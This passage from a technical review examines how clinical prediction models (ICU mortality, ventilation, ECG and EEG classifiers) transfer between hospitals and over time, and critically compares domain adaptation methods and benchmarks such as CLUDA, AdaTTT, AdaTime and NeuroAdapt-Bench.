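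Training on three sources together and testing on the fourth usually gave about the same AUROC as training on the best single source. This helps because a new hospital can't know in advance which single source would suit it best. But the pooled models often overestimated risk, an error that AUROC doesn't measure. The overestimates aren't surprising, since 15.8% of patients died in the Amsterdam data and 5.5% in eICU.

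Rockenschaub and colleagues also tested five methods of domain generalisation, which use differences between training hospitals to prepare a model for an unseen one. None consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data. VREx, which penalises unequal losses across the training hospitals, raised the AUROC for kidney injury in the Swiss data from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 at the other three sources. GroupDRO, which concentrates on the training hospital with the worst loss, did significantly better than ordinary training in two of twelve comparisons and never significantly worse. At the study's threshold of p < 0.1, chance alone would produce about one significant difference in twelve comparisons.

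CORAL, one of the five methods, aligned features across the training hospitals. It changed AUROC by at most 0.006 for death and sepsis. For kidney injury, it raised AUROC by 0.030 in the Swiss data and lowered it by 0.081 at another source. The frequency of kidney injury varies more than that of the other outcomes, from 19% of stays in Amsterdam to 42% in Boston, so the theory that alignment does harm when class proportions differ would predict problems there. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because VREx does not align features and its results varied just as widely.

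Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tried a different approach on nine databases with 400,000 patients. Their method minimises

$$\sum_{e}\Bigl[\sum_{i \in e} r_i^2 + (\gamma - 1)\,n_e\,\bar{r}_e^{\,2}\Bigr]$$

where $r_i$ is the error of prediction *i*, $\bar{r}_e$ is the average error in database *e*, and $n_e$ is the number of observations in it. With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. Suppose a model overestimates creatinine, a marker of kidney function, by 0.1 at one hospital and underestimates it by 0.1 at another. The errors cancel in the overall average, but the extra term still penalises them. Unlike feature alignment, the method does not push hospitals with different rates of disease to look alike.

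The gains were small. For creatinine 24 hours ahead, a boosted-tree version cut the squared error by about 1% at four of the nine databases and by about 3% at a Chinese children's unit, the least similar database. Londschien and colleagues argue that a 1% gain matters because at some sites a hospital would need about twice as many of its own patients to match the improved model. But the external model was least useful at the children's unit, where the percentage gain was largest. A model trained on fewer than 100 local patients did as well there as the one trained on all the external data. Choosing γ is also difficult. Cross-validation among the training databases typically gave values between 1 and 4, which were too low for the most unusual sites.

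Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) examine calibration more closely in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*. They trained a neural network on 14,172 Boston stays to predict death in hospital among patients still in intensive care after 48 hours, then applied it to 54,696 stays at 205 eICU hospitals. AUROC was 0.878 on held-out Boston patients from the same years and 0.809 in eICU. Before testing, they corrected the predicted probabilities using a separate set of Boston patients. The calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of predicted risks is right, was 0.90 to 0.98 in Boston but 0.72 in eICU. With a slope of 0.72, if the model gives one patient ten times another's odds of dying, the observed odds differ only about fivefold.

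If an alert flags the 10% of patients the model puts at highest risk, 62% to 67% of those flagged in Boston die, compared with 48% in eICU. Even so, an average of five such models had a higher AUROC in eICU than APACHE IVa, an established severity score (0.825 versus 0.788), among patients who had both scores.

Part of the loss probably comes from differences in what staff measure. In the Boston data, 99% of stays had a score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside rating of consciousness, compared with 65% of eICU stays. The network's AUROC was 0.852 for eICU patients with that score and 0.775 for those without. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the missing score may not explain the whole gap.

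Changing how the network represented its inputs helped more than any adaptation method in these studies. An earlier version put the statistics of all variables on the same scale and did not label the variables, so only the range of the values distinguished heart rate from oxygen saturation. Adding an identifier for each variable and scaling each one separately raised AUROC by about 0.05 in Boston and by 0.11 in eICU (from 0.699 to 0.809).

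Studies disagree on whether simple models transfer better between hospitals. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026), which compares a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV, concludes that logistic regression and similar models transfer more reliably than boosted trees or neural networks. Uddin and colleagues found the opposite. In their study, logistic regression was only about 0.02 behind boosted trees in Boston, but in eICU it fell to 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the trees. Londschien and colleagues point out that a linear model extrapolates without limit when values leave its training range, whereas a tree's prediction stays constant, which is one possible reason for the larger gap in eICU.

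### Intensive care across years

Data from a single hospital can also shift over time. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor et al., 2019) studied this in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. The public version of MIMIC-III hides the dates of care, so most earlier studies had mixed all years together in training and testing. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years for 21,877 stays and trained models to predict death and stays longer than three days. They ran the usual test with all years mixed together, and also trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones.

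In 2008 the hospital replaced its records system, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model trained on the old codes therefore had almost no usable inputs in the new records. The AUROC of a random forest fell by as much as 0.29 for predicting death and 0.10 for predicting length of stay. Even with retraining every year on all past data, only one of the four model types, a recurrent network that explicitly handles missing values, began to recover, after about two years of new data.

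The remedy was to group the 181 raw variables by hand into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes, for example, fed the same input. This cut the worst losses to 0.06 and 0.03. Automatic methods did less well. Compressing the variables statistically gave lower scores than leaving them raw, and grouping them by their text descriptions helped some model types but not the random forest. The patient population had not changed abruptly, and people who knew what the codes meant could recover most of the lost performance without an adaptation algorithm.

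In 2022, Guo and colleagues tested whether domain generalisation and domain adaptation handle more ordinary changes over time better than standard training does, using four periods of MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2019. Londschien and colleagues cite the study as one of several with mixed or negative results for such methods.

More recent work on the same database found little decline to correct. Uddin and colleagues trained a model on stays from 2008 to 2016. Its AUROC was 0.878 on held-out patients from those years, 0.900 on patients from 2017–2019 and 0.896 on patients from 2020–2022. Mortality had risen to 15.1% in the last period, which overlaps the COVID-19 pandemic. Boosted trees and a recurrent network also scored higher in the later periods, so later patients were probably easier to rank by risk, and a model trained on more recent stays might have scored higher still.

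*Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compares MIMIC-IV stays from 2008–2010 with those from 2020–2022 and finds differences in average heart rate and breathing rate that are also small, though statistically significant. The paper presents this as evidence of drift, but with so many stays, even a clinically trivial difference would be statistically significant.

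Other health systems have seen faster decay. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tested models trained at Mass General Brigham in Boston on data from Duke in North Carolina and from later years. A model trained on a single year of data lost 11.5% of its performance at Duke within two years. The paper's proposed method, ADAPT, lost 2.6%. An existing transfer method lost 5.7% after two years and 24.8% after eight. Another method, maximin, lost only 1.8% over eight years, but this is less impressive because it started with the lowest worst-case AUROC, 0.731.

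### Two methods that report gains

*Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series* (Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Zhang, 2022) introduces CLUDA, which adds two losses to adversarial alignment to stop alignment from mixing up the classes.

The first is a contrastive loss. For each stay, CLUDA makes two altered copies by cropping the history, blanking part of it, dropping some channels and adding noise. It then minimises

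$$-\log \frac{e^{s/\tau}}{e^{s/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where *s* is the similarity between the features of the two copies, $s_j$ is the similarity to a copy of another stay *j*, and τ is a constant. Take τ = 0.1, *s* = 0.9 and a single other stay. If that stay is equally similar, the loss is 0.69. If its similarity drops to 0.5, the loss is 0.02. The network therefore has to keep features that distinguish one patient from another, and it can't achieve alignment by discarding them.

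The other addition pairs each target stay with the most similar source stay and brings their representations closer together. The pairing uses no target labels, so it can match patients with different outcomes. When most patients survive, the source stay most similar to a dying patient's may well be a survivor's.

Ozyurt and colleagues tested CLUDA across MIMIC-IV, from Boston, and the Amsterdam database. The table shows AUROC for death and for decompensation (acute deterioration), with labels from either the other hospital or the test hospital.

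| Outcome and test hospital | No adaptation, labels from other hospital | No adaptation, local labels | CLUDA, labels from other hospital | CLUDA, local labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Amsterdam | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.739 | 0.750 |
| Death, Boston | 0.774 | 0.831 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Decompensation, Amsterdam | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.825 |
| Decompensation, Boston | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.774 | 0.832 |

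CLUDA improved every transfer, by 0.015 to 0.030. For predicting death in Amsterdam, the transferred model beat an ordinary model trained there. But CLUDA improved the locally trained model almost as much, so the gap between transferred and local models only shrank from 0.012 to 0.011. Most of the gain there came from a better network in general, and little came from adapting between the two hospitals. The evidence for adaptation is stronger for decompensation in Boston, where the gap shrank from 0.086 to 0.058.

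The baseline AUROC was also low. Rockenschaub and colleagues reported AUROCs of about 0.84 or higher for predicting death at all four of their sources, including Amsterdam. Their task was different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a method that adds 0.03 to a weak model's AUROC may add less to a strong model's.

Older alignment methods made little difference in the same tests. When predicting death in Boston, CDAN scored 0.772 and Deep CORAL 0.777, compared with 0.774 without adaptation. Across twelve transfers between age groups within MIMIC-IV, the average score was 0.750 without adaptation and 0.773 with CLUDA. Of the ten rival methods, six averaged below 0.750, and the best improved on no adaptation by only 0.006.

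AdaTTT is a test-time method. Lu and Nemati (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, built it to predict the need for a ventilator 24 hours ahead. It works as follows:

1. During training, the network learns the prediction task together with a second task that needs no labels, filling in hidden entries of a patient's record.
2. In use, AdaTTT hides some entries of the new record and takes five gradient steps to fill them in better. It hides the entries that matter most to the prediction more often.
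3. A further loss keeps the patient's features close to at least some of four prototypes, which represent typical patients from the training data.
4. The adapted network makes its prediction, and its weights return to their original values before the next one.

Lu and Nemati compared AdaTTT with eight existing methods, including T3A and Tent. The training data were 24,943 admissions to Site A, an unnamed hospital, between 2016 and 2023. AUROC is given as a percentage.

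| Test data | Ventilated | No adaptation | T3A | AdaTTT | Existing methods that did worse than no adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, 2024 | 104 of 1,835 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 7 of 8 |
| Site B | 141 of 2,564 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.1 | 7 of 8 |
| MIMIC-IV | 244 of 2,069 | 75.3 | 76.1 | 77.2 | 2 of 8, and one level |

Negative transfer occurs when adaptation leaves a model worse than no adaptation. Existing methods usually caused it at Sites A and B, where the unadapted model already worked fairly well. Most of them helped on MIMIC-IV, where the unadapted model had lost almost nine points. A hospital without labelled patients cannot directly tell which of these situations it is in.

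AdaTTT scored highest on all three sets, but by small margins. The published standard errors, at most 0.1 points for AdaTTT, cover only random variation between repeated runs. Site A had 104 ventilated patients, so each AUROC there is uncertain by roughly ±5 points from patient sampling alone. Comparing two methods on the same patients is more precise, but the 0.35-point gain at Site B could easily be due to chance.

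Lu and Nemati also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better. AdaTTT improved it from 0.089 to 0.086 at Site A, but predicting the average risk of 5.7% for every patient would score 0.053. Unless they computed the score from hourly predictions with a much higher rate of positives, the model's probabilities were worse than that constant prediction both before and after adaptation.

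Lu and Nemati note two limits of the method. It may fail under extreme conditional shift, such as a change in clinical practice, and it adds about 0.3 seconds of computing time per gradient step. Returning the weights to their original values between patients was also important. When Lu and Nemati let the changes accumulate instead, performance at Site B and on MIMIC-IV first rose and then gradually deteriorated.

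Models that learn from labelled patients at one hospital after another can deteriorate too. In an older study, *Continual learning of longitudinal health records*, Armstrong and Clifton updated mortality models this way on eICU. After 35 hospitals, plain updating gave an average balanced accuracy of about 52% across those hospitals, where 50% is chance. They recommend methods that store and reuse data from some earlier patients, but only one of the three they tested clearly beat plain updating, with 54% to 58%. The models were weak whatever the method, as even retraining on all the data gave only 56% to 57%.

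### ECG models at new hospitals

ECG results range from almost no change in performance to a large loss. Among older studies, the results of Kalmady, Salimi and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms*, are at the favourable end of this range. They trained a network to recognise 15 heart conditions using 1.6 million ECGs from 14 hospitals in Alberta, Canada. They then retrained it twice, each time leaving out one of the two largest hospitals for testing and excluding patients who had been to both the training and test hospitals. Average AUROC was 1.38% higher than in the main test at one hospital and 1.34% lower at the other.

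The network still performed well without the excluded hospitals, each of which had supplied between a quarter and a third of the ECGs. But the main test used patients from all the hospitals, so comparing the two percentages mixes the effect of transfer with differences in how hard the patients were to diagnose. All the ECG machines came from one manufacturer, and all the diagnoses came from one health system's administrative codes. Kalmady and colleagues acknowledge both points, and could find no outside dataset with matching labels. Their result shows that a model can transfer between hospitals that share equipment and coding, which is useful to a health system like Alberta's but gives little evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital elsewhere.

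*Deep Learning–Based Electrocardiogram Model (EIANet) to Predict Emergency Department Cardiac Arrest* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that uses an ECG taken on arrival to predict whether a patient will have a cardiac arrest in the emergency department. AUROC fell from 0.896 at the hospital that supplied the training data to 0.803 at another hospital in Taiwan, and the F1 score fell from 0.805 to 0.650. Sampling error on the difference in AUROC is about 0.05 either way, which is too small to explain the decline.

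Several things could explain it. The network was trained on 1,117 ECGs, compared with nearly a million in Alberta. Its input was an image of the printed report, so layout and line thickness could differ between hospitals, although the software removed grid lines and lead labels first. The patients also differed, with half of the arrests at the second hospital happening within 2.5 hours, compared with about 5 to 7 hours at the first. The outcome is also less clear-cut than a diagnosis, because it depends partly on what staff do before the arrest.

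*Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* by Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026) attributes much of the problem to equipment. The review cites recent work on ECG foundation models in which standardised preprocessing was critical to avoid "catastrophic performance drops" at sites with different machines. This resembles Nestor and colleagues' finding on database codes, in that a known difference in recording is often easier to remove before training than to adapt to afterwards.

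### Why the results differ

The variety of the training data is one likely reason. Rockenschaub and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers struggled to find groups of hospitals within eICU where ordinary models fail. They suggest that with 208 hospitals in the database, nearly every test hospital resembles at least one training hospital, which leaves generalisation methods with no failures to correct. With only three or four sources, there are plenty of failures to correct, but a method may have too few examples to learn how hospitals differ.

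*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, a meta-analysis of models that predict death in intensive care, found higher pooled AUROCs in single-centre studies than in multicentre ones. Single-centre studies often tested models on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, so their higher AUROCs are not a reason to prefer a single-centre model.

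The outcome being predicted probably matters most. Death means the same thing everywhere, even if its causes and frequency vary. Whether a patient goes on a ventilator or into intensive care depends on local decisions, so the same signals can lead to different labels. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* describes an extreme case from children's hospitals. Models that predicted whether a child would need intensive care performed very well on independent data from many institutions, but much worse at one hospital. New models trained on that hospital's own patients, with the same method and variables, performed very well. The researchers think the main reason is that a child's place of care depends on free beds, staffing and local protocols. Matching the children's vital signs between hospitals would not account for these factors.

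## Benchmarks that compare adaptation methods on the same data

Studies that introduce an adaptation method are hard to compare, because each uses its own patients, network and way of choosing settings. A benchmark runs many methods on the same data with the same network, so differences in score come mostly from the methods. Ragab and colleagues also built their benchmark, AdaTime, to address how settings are chosen. According to their table, six of the 11 papers whose methods they tested had used target labels to choose settings such as the weight of the alignment loss, and three more did not say how they chose. A hospital without labels can't tune a method that way, so it should expect lower scores than those six papers report.

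### Sleep staging in AdaTime

AdaTime is an older benchmark with five datasets. The only medical one contains single-channel EEG from healthy sleepers. A network trains on one person's labelled recordings (the source) and adapts to another person's unlabelled ones (the target). Ragab and colleagues gave all 11 methods, including DANN, CDAN and Deep CORAL, the same small convolutional network and tried 100 combinations of settings for each method.

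| Sleep staging | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the source person, no adaptation | 51.67 |
| Average of 11 methods, settings chosen by source error | 59.70 |
| Best method, settings chosen without target labels | 61.18 |
| Best method, settings chosen with target labels | 63.47 |
| Trained on the target person's labels | 72.09 |

All 11 methods beat the unadapted network, whichever rule was used to choose their settings, which is good evidence that alignment can help with new patients. But even when target labels were used to choose the settings, the best method closed only 58% of the 20.4-point gap between training on source data and training on target data. Without target labels, the best method closed 47% of the gap and the average method closed 39%, but a hospital would need labels to find out which method was best.

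These gains may be larger than a hospital would see, because each source model was trained on only one person. A training set of several hundred people already includes much of the variation between them, and the gains were smaller when Li and colleagues trained on several hundred sleepers. The target-trained score is probably a little high too, because Ragab and colleagues split each person's epochs at random and therefore tested the target-trained network on epochs close in time to its training epochs.

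Adapting the model at all mattered more than which method was used. When the methods were tuned with target labels, nine of the 11 scored within two points of each other. The three methods designed for time series did no better than those developed for image recognition.

### One type of shift at a time

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou and colleagues tested 20 simpler methods that adapt a fixed set of features instead of training a network. Some of the data are simulated, with two classes of points in a plane and one known type of shift. The only medical-style recordings are EEGs from nine people who imagined moving their right hand, left hand, feet or tongue. The source and target are two sessions with the same person, so these results apply to changes between sessions, not to new patients.

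The table gives accuracy for three of the methods. The reweighting method corrects for label shift by giving source examples more or less weight. Optimal-transport mapping moves the source points onto the target points with as little total movement as possible.

| | Simulated covariate shift | Simulated label shift | Simulated conditional shift | EEG, new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
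| Reweighting for label shift | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| CORAL | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Optimal-transport mapping | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Trained on target labels | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Optimal-transport mapping closed the whole gap under conditional shift, but cut accuracy from 85% to 57% under label shift. This is as expected from the theory, because the method has to match all of the source with all of the target. CORAL showed the same pattern more mildly. It also lost 14 points under covariate shift, where moving the source points can only blur the relation between signal and label. Reweighting gained almost nothing anywhere, but it never lost more than two points in these four columns.

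On EEG, CORAL closed seven points of the nine-point gap between training on source data and training on target data. A linear form of optimal transport did nearly as well, at 0.61. Both methods apply a single linear transformation to all of the data, which suits EEG because the signal reaches the electrodes as an approximately linear mixture. Experimenters also usually ask participants to make each movement equally often, so there was probably little label shift. The ordinary optimal-transport mapping can move each point separately, so with 288 trials per person and 253 features it could easily fit noise.

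Of the 19 other methods that could run on the EEG data, three beat the unadapted model and 13 did worse. Three of those 13 scored 0.25 or 0.26, about what chance would give with four classes.

Lalou and colleagues also tried seven neural-network methods on the same EEGs, and none improved on the unadapted network's score of 0.54. A network trained on target labels reached only 0.56, so adaptation had little room to help. DANN fell to 0.41, and a 13-point drop is a lot to risk for a possible gain of two points, even though these figures come from a single split of the data.

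### Choosing settings without target labels

A hospital with no labelled recordings has to choose a method's settings without measuring accuracy on its own data. Lalou and colleagues calculated how well six criteria for doing this correlated with true target accuracy across all their datasets and methods. For comparison, scoring with target labels gave a correlation of 0.98.

| Criterion | Settings it favours | Correlation with target accuracy |
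|---|---|---|
| Circular validation | Those that recover the source labels after adapting to the target and back | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | Those that do well on source examples resembling the target | 0.56 |
| MixVal | Those that give consistent predictions for mixtures of target examples | 0.34 |
| Deep embedded validation (DEV) | As importance weighting, but with features from inside the model | 0.06 or less |
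| Prediction entropy | Those that give confident predictions | 0.06 or less |
| Soft neighbourhood density | Those that group target examples into tight clusters | 0.06 or less |

Prediction entropy would be a particularly bad way to tune Tent, which minimises entropy directly.

Even circular validation can give a perfect score to a failed adaptation. If adaptation swaps wakefulness and sleep in the target, adapting back can swap them again, so that every source label comes out right. Lalou and colleagues do not describe such a case, but they report that when either of the two best criteria scored near 1, accuracy ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. Their correlations also pool easy and hard datasets. A criterion can look good in such a pool because it scores higher on easy datasets, but a hospital needs it to rank settings on one dataset.

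AdaTime's results are more encouraging, at least for sleep. The simplest rule, choosing the settings with the lowest error on held-out source data, lowered macro-F1 by an average of only 0.9 points across the 11 methods compared with choosing settings using target labels. DEV lowered it by 3.4 points. One method, DIRT-T, scored 61.4 with target labels and 52.5 with DEV, which is less than a point above no adaptation. Ragab and colleagues recommend DEV for imbalanced data because it did well on one set of activity recordings and one of machine faults, but it was the worst of their rules on sleep stages, which are also imbalanced.

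They also tried a compromise, labeling five target examples of each class and using them only to choose settings. For sleep, that means 25 epochs, or twelve and a half minutes of recording. The average score was 59.3, slightly below the 59.7 from choosing settings by source error alone. Twenty-five epochs are probably too few to distinguish settings whose true scores differ by a point or two.

The two benchmarks' results are more consistent than they seem. On AdaTime's sleep data, most reasonable settings gave similar scores, so using a weak criterion to choose among them lowered scores little. In *SKADA-Bench*, some methods lost up to 10% of their accuracy when the best label-free criterion replaced target labels. Lalou and colleagues suspect that these methods had the most settings or were the most sensitive to them. CORAL and linear optimal transport have no settings to choose in their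 original form, which is a practical advantage for a hospital without labels.

### Missing and unfamiliar classes

In AdaTime, Ragab and colleagues excluded anyone whose recordings lacked one of the classes, so that source and target would share the same classes. This is a sensible way to make methods comparable, but it removes the most severe form of label shift. A patient with badly disturbed sleep may have no N3, and a short recording may contain no REM sleep. AdaTime's results therefore can't show how alignment affects such patients, for whom the theory gives most reason to worry.

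Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation*, created the mismatch on purpose. They removed one class from the source and a different one from the target. The model then has to classify the shared classes correctly and mark everything else as unknown. Their score is

$$H = \frac{2\,A_C\,A_U}{A_C + A_U}$$

where $A_C$ is the accuracy on shared classes and $A_U$ the accuracy on the unknown class. A model with 90% on shared classes and 30% on the unknown one scores 45%.

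Another benchmark tested six methods with four networks on the same sleep recordings as AdaTime, and 14 of the 24 combinations scored below 50%. The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of method. UAN, an adversarial method, achieved the best sleep result, 57.6%, with one network but scored only 30.2% with another.

Adaptation is harder without the source data. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods that work without it. On sleep data, an ordinary convolutional network had the best score, 49.5%. Three pretrained foundation models, kept frozen except for a small added network, scored between 27% and 37%.

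Most of these methods mark a recording as unknown when the model's highest class probability falls below a threshold. A wide range of thresholds works about equally well for images, but Mussard and colleagues found that the useful range for recordings of human activity was narrow and differed from one pair of people to the next. They propose setting the threshold from the distribution of the model's confidence on unlabelled target data. For sleep, this changed scores by between −14.6 and +12.4 points, with more gains than losses. In both studies, the researchers chose the remaining settings using labelled targets from other people, so a hospital with no labels would probably get worse results.

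### Test-time adaptation of EEG foundation models

Lee and colleagues built the most relevant benchmark for current EEG models, NeuroAdapt-Bench. It covers three test-time adaptation methods (Tent, SHOT and T3A), four foundation model variants and five datasets. They froze each foundation model and trained a small classifier on labelled recordings from each dataset. They then adapted the combined model to unlabelled recordings from other patients in the same dataset.

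Two of the datasets, from Temple University Hospital, were part of the foundation models' pretraining data, so testing on them measures adaptation to new patients. Two others, one of epileptic seizures and one of sleep, were not in most of the models' pretraining data. The fifth contains sleep recordings from electrodes in the ear, a type of recording that none of the models were pretrained on. The table shows balanced accuracy without adaptation and the change in points after it. Each range covers the four model variants.

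| Dataset | No adaptation (%) | T3A | Tent | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG events, new patients | 36.9 to 49.4 | +1.2 to +9.5 | −25.0 to −10.1 | −21.0 to +2.4 |
| Normal or abnormal EEG, new patients | 74.9 to 81.0 | −2.7 to −0.3 | −24.8 to −16.6 | −24.7 to −3.0 |
| Seizures, new dataset | 50.0 to 60.8 | 0.0 to +18.9 | −6.3 to 0.0 | −1.8 to +1.4 |
| Sleep stages, new dataset | 51.4 to 65.1 | −4.2 to +2.2 | −31.2 to −7.6 | −41.8 to +0.4 |
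| Sleep stages, ear-EEG | 23.8 to 40.0 | −0.5 to +4.8 | −6.4 to −0.1 | −6.8 to 0.0 |

Lee and colleagues made 180 comparisons between adapted and unadapted models, using three measures of performance for each dataset. Adaptation made performance significantly worse in 128 comparisons and significantly better in 17. The tests compare five repeated runs on the same test patients, so they show that the changes are repeatable but not that they would recur in other patients. Many of the losses are so large that this limitation hardly matters.

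Some models failed completely. On the sleep data, SHOT lowered the balanced accuracy of the model CBraMod from 51.4% to 19.9%, where chance is 20%. Its kappa fell from 0.55 to zero, and its F1 score weighted by class size was 0.03, much lower than random guessing would give. These results are consistent with a model that assigns almost every epoch to the same uncommon class. SHOT's diversity term was not enough to prevent this at its default strength.

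T3A was far more stable and produced 13 of the 17 significant gains. Ten of those were in balanced accuracy, which overstates T3A's benefit. The largest was in seizure detection with the foundation model REVE-Base, where balanced accuracy rose 18.9 points, from 55.2% to 74.1%. In the same test, AUROC rose only from 0.843 to 0.853, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects the share of alarms that are correct at each level of sensitivity, fell from 0.318 to 0.310.

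So with T3A the model ranked seizures above other EEG about as well as before, and the gain came from classifying more segments as seizures. Changing the threshold could have produced much the same gain. If the scores for seizures and non-seizures followed two normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.843 would allow a balanced accuracy of 76% at the best threshold, without adaptation. Finding that threshold requires some labelled seizures, but T3A doesn't, so it still helps a hospital that has none.

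Balanced accuracy alone can also hide damage from adaptation. T3A raised the foundation model TFM-Tokenizer's balanced accuracy for seizures by 6.7 points but lowered its AUROC from 0.864 to 0.723. SHOT left REVE-Base's balanced accuracy almost unchanged but cut its AUROC to 0.518, so the adapted model could barely tell a seizure from anything else.

On the sleep data, T3A changed balanced accuracy by only a few points but lowered kappa in all four models, by 0.13 to 0.23. Common stages dominate kappa but not balanced accuracy, so T3A was probably relabelling epochs from common stages as rare ones. This may be because T3A scores an epoch only by its match with each class's template, whereas an ordinary classifier usually adds a constant for each class, which lets it favour common classes when the signal is ambiguous.

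T3A looks best on ear-EEG. It improved CBraMod on all three measures and raised the balanced accuracy of both versions of REVE by 2 to 4 points, but the best adapted model reached only 42% on this six-class task.

These methods run too quickly for computing time to explain reluctance to use them. Tent and T3A took a few millionths of a second per segment of EEG, and even SHOT took at most a few thousandths on the researchers' hardware. Larger batches sometimes reduced the losses but didn't bring consistent gains.

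There are good reasons not to generalise these results to all test-time adaptation. Lee and colleagues tested three generic methods but none designed for EEG, such as Riemannian re-centring. They used the methods' default settings because tuning on each dataset would have required target labels. Every classifier had also learned from labelled recordings in the dataset it was tested on, so the new datasets and the ear recordings were new only to the pretrained part of the model. The table includes no test of a classifier trained at one hospital or on one device and then applied to another. Lu and Nemati's results in intensive care suggest that adaptation has the most to correct in those cases.

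Lee and colleagues did not test calibration either, which is a serious gap for methods that minimise entropy, such as Tent and SHOT.

### Why papers that introduce a method report steadier gains

*MedTS-TTT* (2026) reports much more favourable results for adaptation. Chen and colleagues tested their network on two EEG and two ECG datasets, using splits that shared no patients. The network ranked first in 11 of 12 comparisons with nine other networks. When they removed the part that adapts during use, average accuracy fell by 5.04 points.

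The nine models compared with *MedTS-TTT* do not adapt and have different architectures, so the comparison mixes the effect of adaptation with that of a new design. The average margin over the strongest of them, MedGNN, was small, at 0.90 points of accuracy, 0.65 of macro-F1 and 0.83 of AUROC. On one Alzheimer's disease dataset, the lead in accuracy was 0.4 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.1 across repeated runs of *MedTS-TTT*, but the lead in AUROC was more convincing, at 4.0 points.

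The loss of 5.04 points seems to be stronger evidence, since it compares the network with a version of itself. But that version, at about 70% accuracy, is some four points worse than MedGNN, which never adapts. The reason may lie in what else the adaptive part does. The network cuts a recording into short patches. For each patch *i* it computes a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$, two lists of numbers that describe the patch. It then takes one gradient step on a small matrix *W*, using a target that it constructs from the recording itself, and applies the updated matrix to the queries. Written out for one patch, the result is

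$$\Delta_i = q_i W - \eta \sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, g_j$$

where η is the step size and $g_j$ is the gradient from patch *j*. The sum runs over every patch in the recording, and the patches whose keys best match the query count most. This is very close to attention, the standard way for a network to relate distant parts of a signal. The rest of each layer uses only short-range filters. Removing the adaptive part therefore also removes the network's main way of connecting one part of a recording with another, and that alone could cost several points. Putting an ordinary attention layer of the same size in its place would be a fairer test of adaptation.

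Chen and colleagues tried a standard test-time training module in the same position. It scored 3.63 points below their own version, which puts it only about 1.4 points above using no module.

Some of the disagreement probably reflects real advantages in the design of *MedTS-TTT*. Tent, SHOT and T3A adapt a model that was not trained for adaptation. *MedTS-TTT* also performs its updates during training, so the network learns from the labelled source data to make updates that help with the diagnosis. Each recording gets its own update, which does not carry over to the next. This avoids the gradual deterioration that Lu and Nemati saw when they let changes accumulate.

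Another difference is that people who develop a method tune it until it works on the datasets they report, whereas a benchmark usually runs it with default settings or a fixed search. Developers' results therefore tend to overstate what a new user will get, while benchmark results can understate what a careful user could get. Chen and colleagues limited this problem by using one configuration for all four datasets and using separate validation patients to decide when to stop training.

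Lee and colleagues did not test a network trained to adapt, and Chen and colleagues did not apply Tent, SHOT or T3A to their own network or to MedGNN. Running all these methods from the same trained networks, on the same unseen patients, would show how much of the advantage comes from learning to adapt during training.

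## What alignment does to rare events and clinical context

In continuous heart monitoring, nearly every beat is normal, and clinicians are looking for the rare abnormal ones. An average score can hide how adaptation affects these abnormal beats. Kim examined each type of heartbeat across nine versions of the same model, which makes it possible to see where the errors come from.

### Heartbeats that share a pathway

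A normal heartbeat reaches the ventricles through the atrioventricular node and then the His–Purkinje system, a network of fast-conducting fibres. Supraventricular beats usually take the same route. Ventricular beats spread from cell to cell through the muscle, and fusion beats combine the two patterns.

Electrode position and chest shape affect how all these beats look on the ECG, but the effect depends on the path of the electrical wave. A correction learned from a patient's normal beats should therefore suit that patient's supraventricular beats, but there is no reason to expect it to suit the ventricular ones.

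Kim's network turns the waveform of each beat into an 8 × 8 covariance matrix. Each class has a prototype, which is the average matrix for that class in the source data. The network scores a beat by its distance from each prototype and by the timing of the beats around it. Adapting to a new recording takes four steps:

1. From the first five minutes, select beats that are very likely to be normal, without using labels.
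2. Average their matrices to get $M_N$.
3. Find the symmetric matrix *A* that turns the source's normal prototype $P_N$ into this average, so that $A P_N A^{\top} = M_N$.
4. Apply *A* to the normal and supraventricular prototypes, and leave the ventricular and fusion prototypes where they are.

With a single channel, the matrices are variances. If the normal prototype is 4 and the patient's normal beats have an average variance of 9, *A* is 1.5. A supraventricular prototype of 5 then becomes 1.5² × 5 = 11.25, while the network stays the same.

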